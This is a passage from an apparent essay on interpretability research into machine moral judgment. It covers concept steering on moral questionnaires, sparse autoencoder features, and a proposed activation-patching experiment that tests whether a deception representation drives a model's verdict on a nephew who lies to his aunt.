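A positive *α* pushes the model towards the concept, and a negative *α* pushes it away. The models answered a standard psychological questionnaire in which people rate statements about their moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept, the answers moved steadily in the expected direction as *α* changed. Pushing a model towards loyalty raised its ratings of statements about loyalty, and pushing it away lowered them.

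The researchers also tried a finer method, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with the ten features closest to a concept had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction.

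These results are better evidence than a probe could provide, because they show that changing a moral representation changes what a model does. But they have two weaknesses as evidence about grounds. First, a questionnaire about values does not test verdicts on cases, and a model that rates fairness as very important may still overlook an unfair contract. Second, steering also shifted the models' answers about politics and about values in general, so it may have changed their whole outlook and not just how they responded to one kind of reason.

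The other weakness of steering is that it shows how a model would answer if its activity were different, not what normally produces its answers. A strong enough push towards "care" might make a model talk about care even if its ordinary verdicts depended on something else. Reblitz-Richardson also ran some preliminary steering experiments, and found that removing the direction for a moral concern changed how a model continued text about that concern. Adding a direction had the largest effects when the push was much stronger than anything in the model's normal activity. The experiments did not include a comparison with a random direction, so we do not know how much of the effect any similar disturbance would have had.

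### An experiment on the lie

A better experiment would focus on one ground, such as deceiving someone for gain, and on verdicts about particular acts. It could go as follows.

Researchers first write many pairs of stories that differ only in whether someone is telling the truth. They avoid words such as "lie" and "falsely", and vary the situation widely from pair to pair, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting a word or a familiar kind of fraud. They train a probe on some of the pairs and check that it works on the others. The trained probe gives them a direction *w* for deception, which they scale to length 1.

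They then give the model the story of the nephew who lies. Before it answers, they replace the part of its activity that represents deception with the corresponding part from the story in which he is honest. If *h* is the model's activity on the lying story and *h*′ its activity on the honest one, the new activity is

*h* + (*w*·*h*′ − *w*·*h*)*w*

where *w*·*h* measures how far *h* extends in the direction *w*. This leaves everything at right angles to *w* as it was, including, with luck, the aunt, the savings and the story about an operation. It also keeps the size of the change realistic, because the new value comes from a story that the model has actually read.

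If the lie produces the verdict, the model should now clear the nephew, even though the text still contains the lie. But it might also clear him because the direction represents disapproval in general. To rule this out, the researchers can use a third story in which the nephew both lies to his aunt and threatens never to visit her again. Putting in the value from the honest story should not clear him here, because the threat was also wrong. They can also reverse the experiment by putting the value from the lying story into the honest one. The table shows the expected results under three hypotheses.

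| Story and change | The lie produces the verdict | The model represents the lie but does not use it | The direction represents general disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lies; put in the honest value | fine | wrong | fine |
| He lies and threatens; put in the honest value | wrong | wrong | fine |
| He is honest; put in the lying value | wrong | fine | wrong |

As controls, the researchers should make changes of the same size in random directions and in the direction for an irrelevant fact, such as the city where the aunt lives. Neither kind of change should affect the verdict. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with swindles that don't involve aunts or illness, since a model might base its verdict on deception in familiar cases and on a cruder rule elsewhere.

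A negative result would be hard to interpret. The model might represent deception in several places, so that changing one leaves the others to produce the same verdict, or in a way that no single direction captures. A positive result would be much more informative. It would show that the model condemned the nephew because it represented him as deceiving his aunt, which is what the weaker reading of the sceptic's first premise requires.

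The same experiment could test the model's explanations if the researchers also asked the model, after each change, why it gave its verdict. If putting in the honest value made the model clear the nephew and stop mentioning a lie, the verdict and the explanation would depend on the same representation, unlike those of the two clerks who never communicate. If the model cleared him but still explained that he had deceived his aunt, it would be giving a reason that its verdict had not depended on, like the second clerk repeating a reason that the first had not used.
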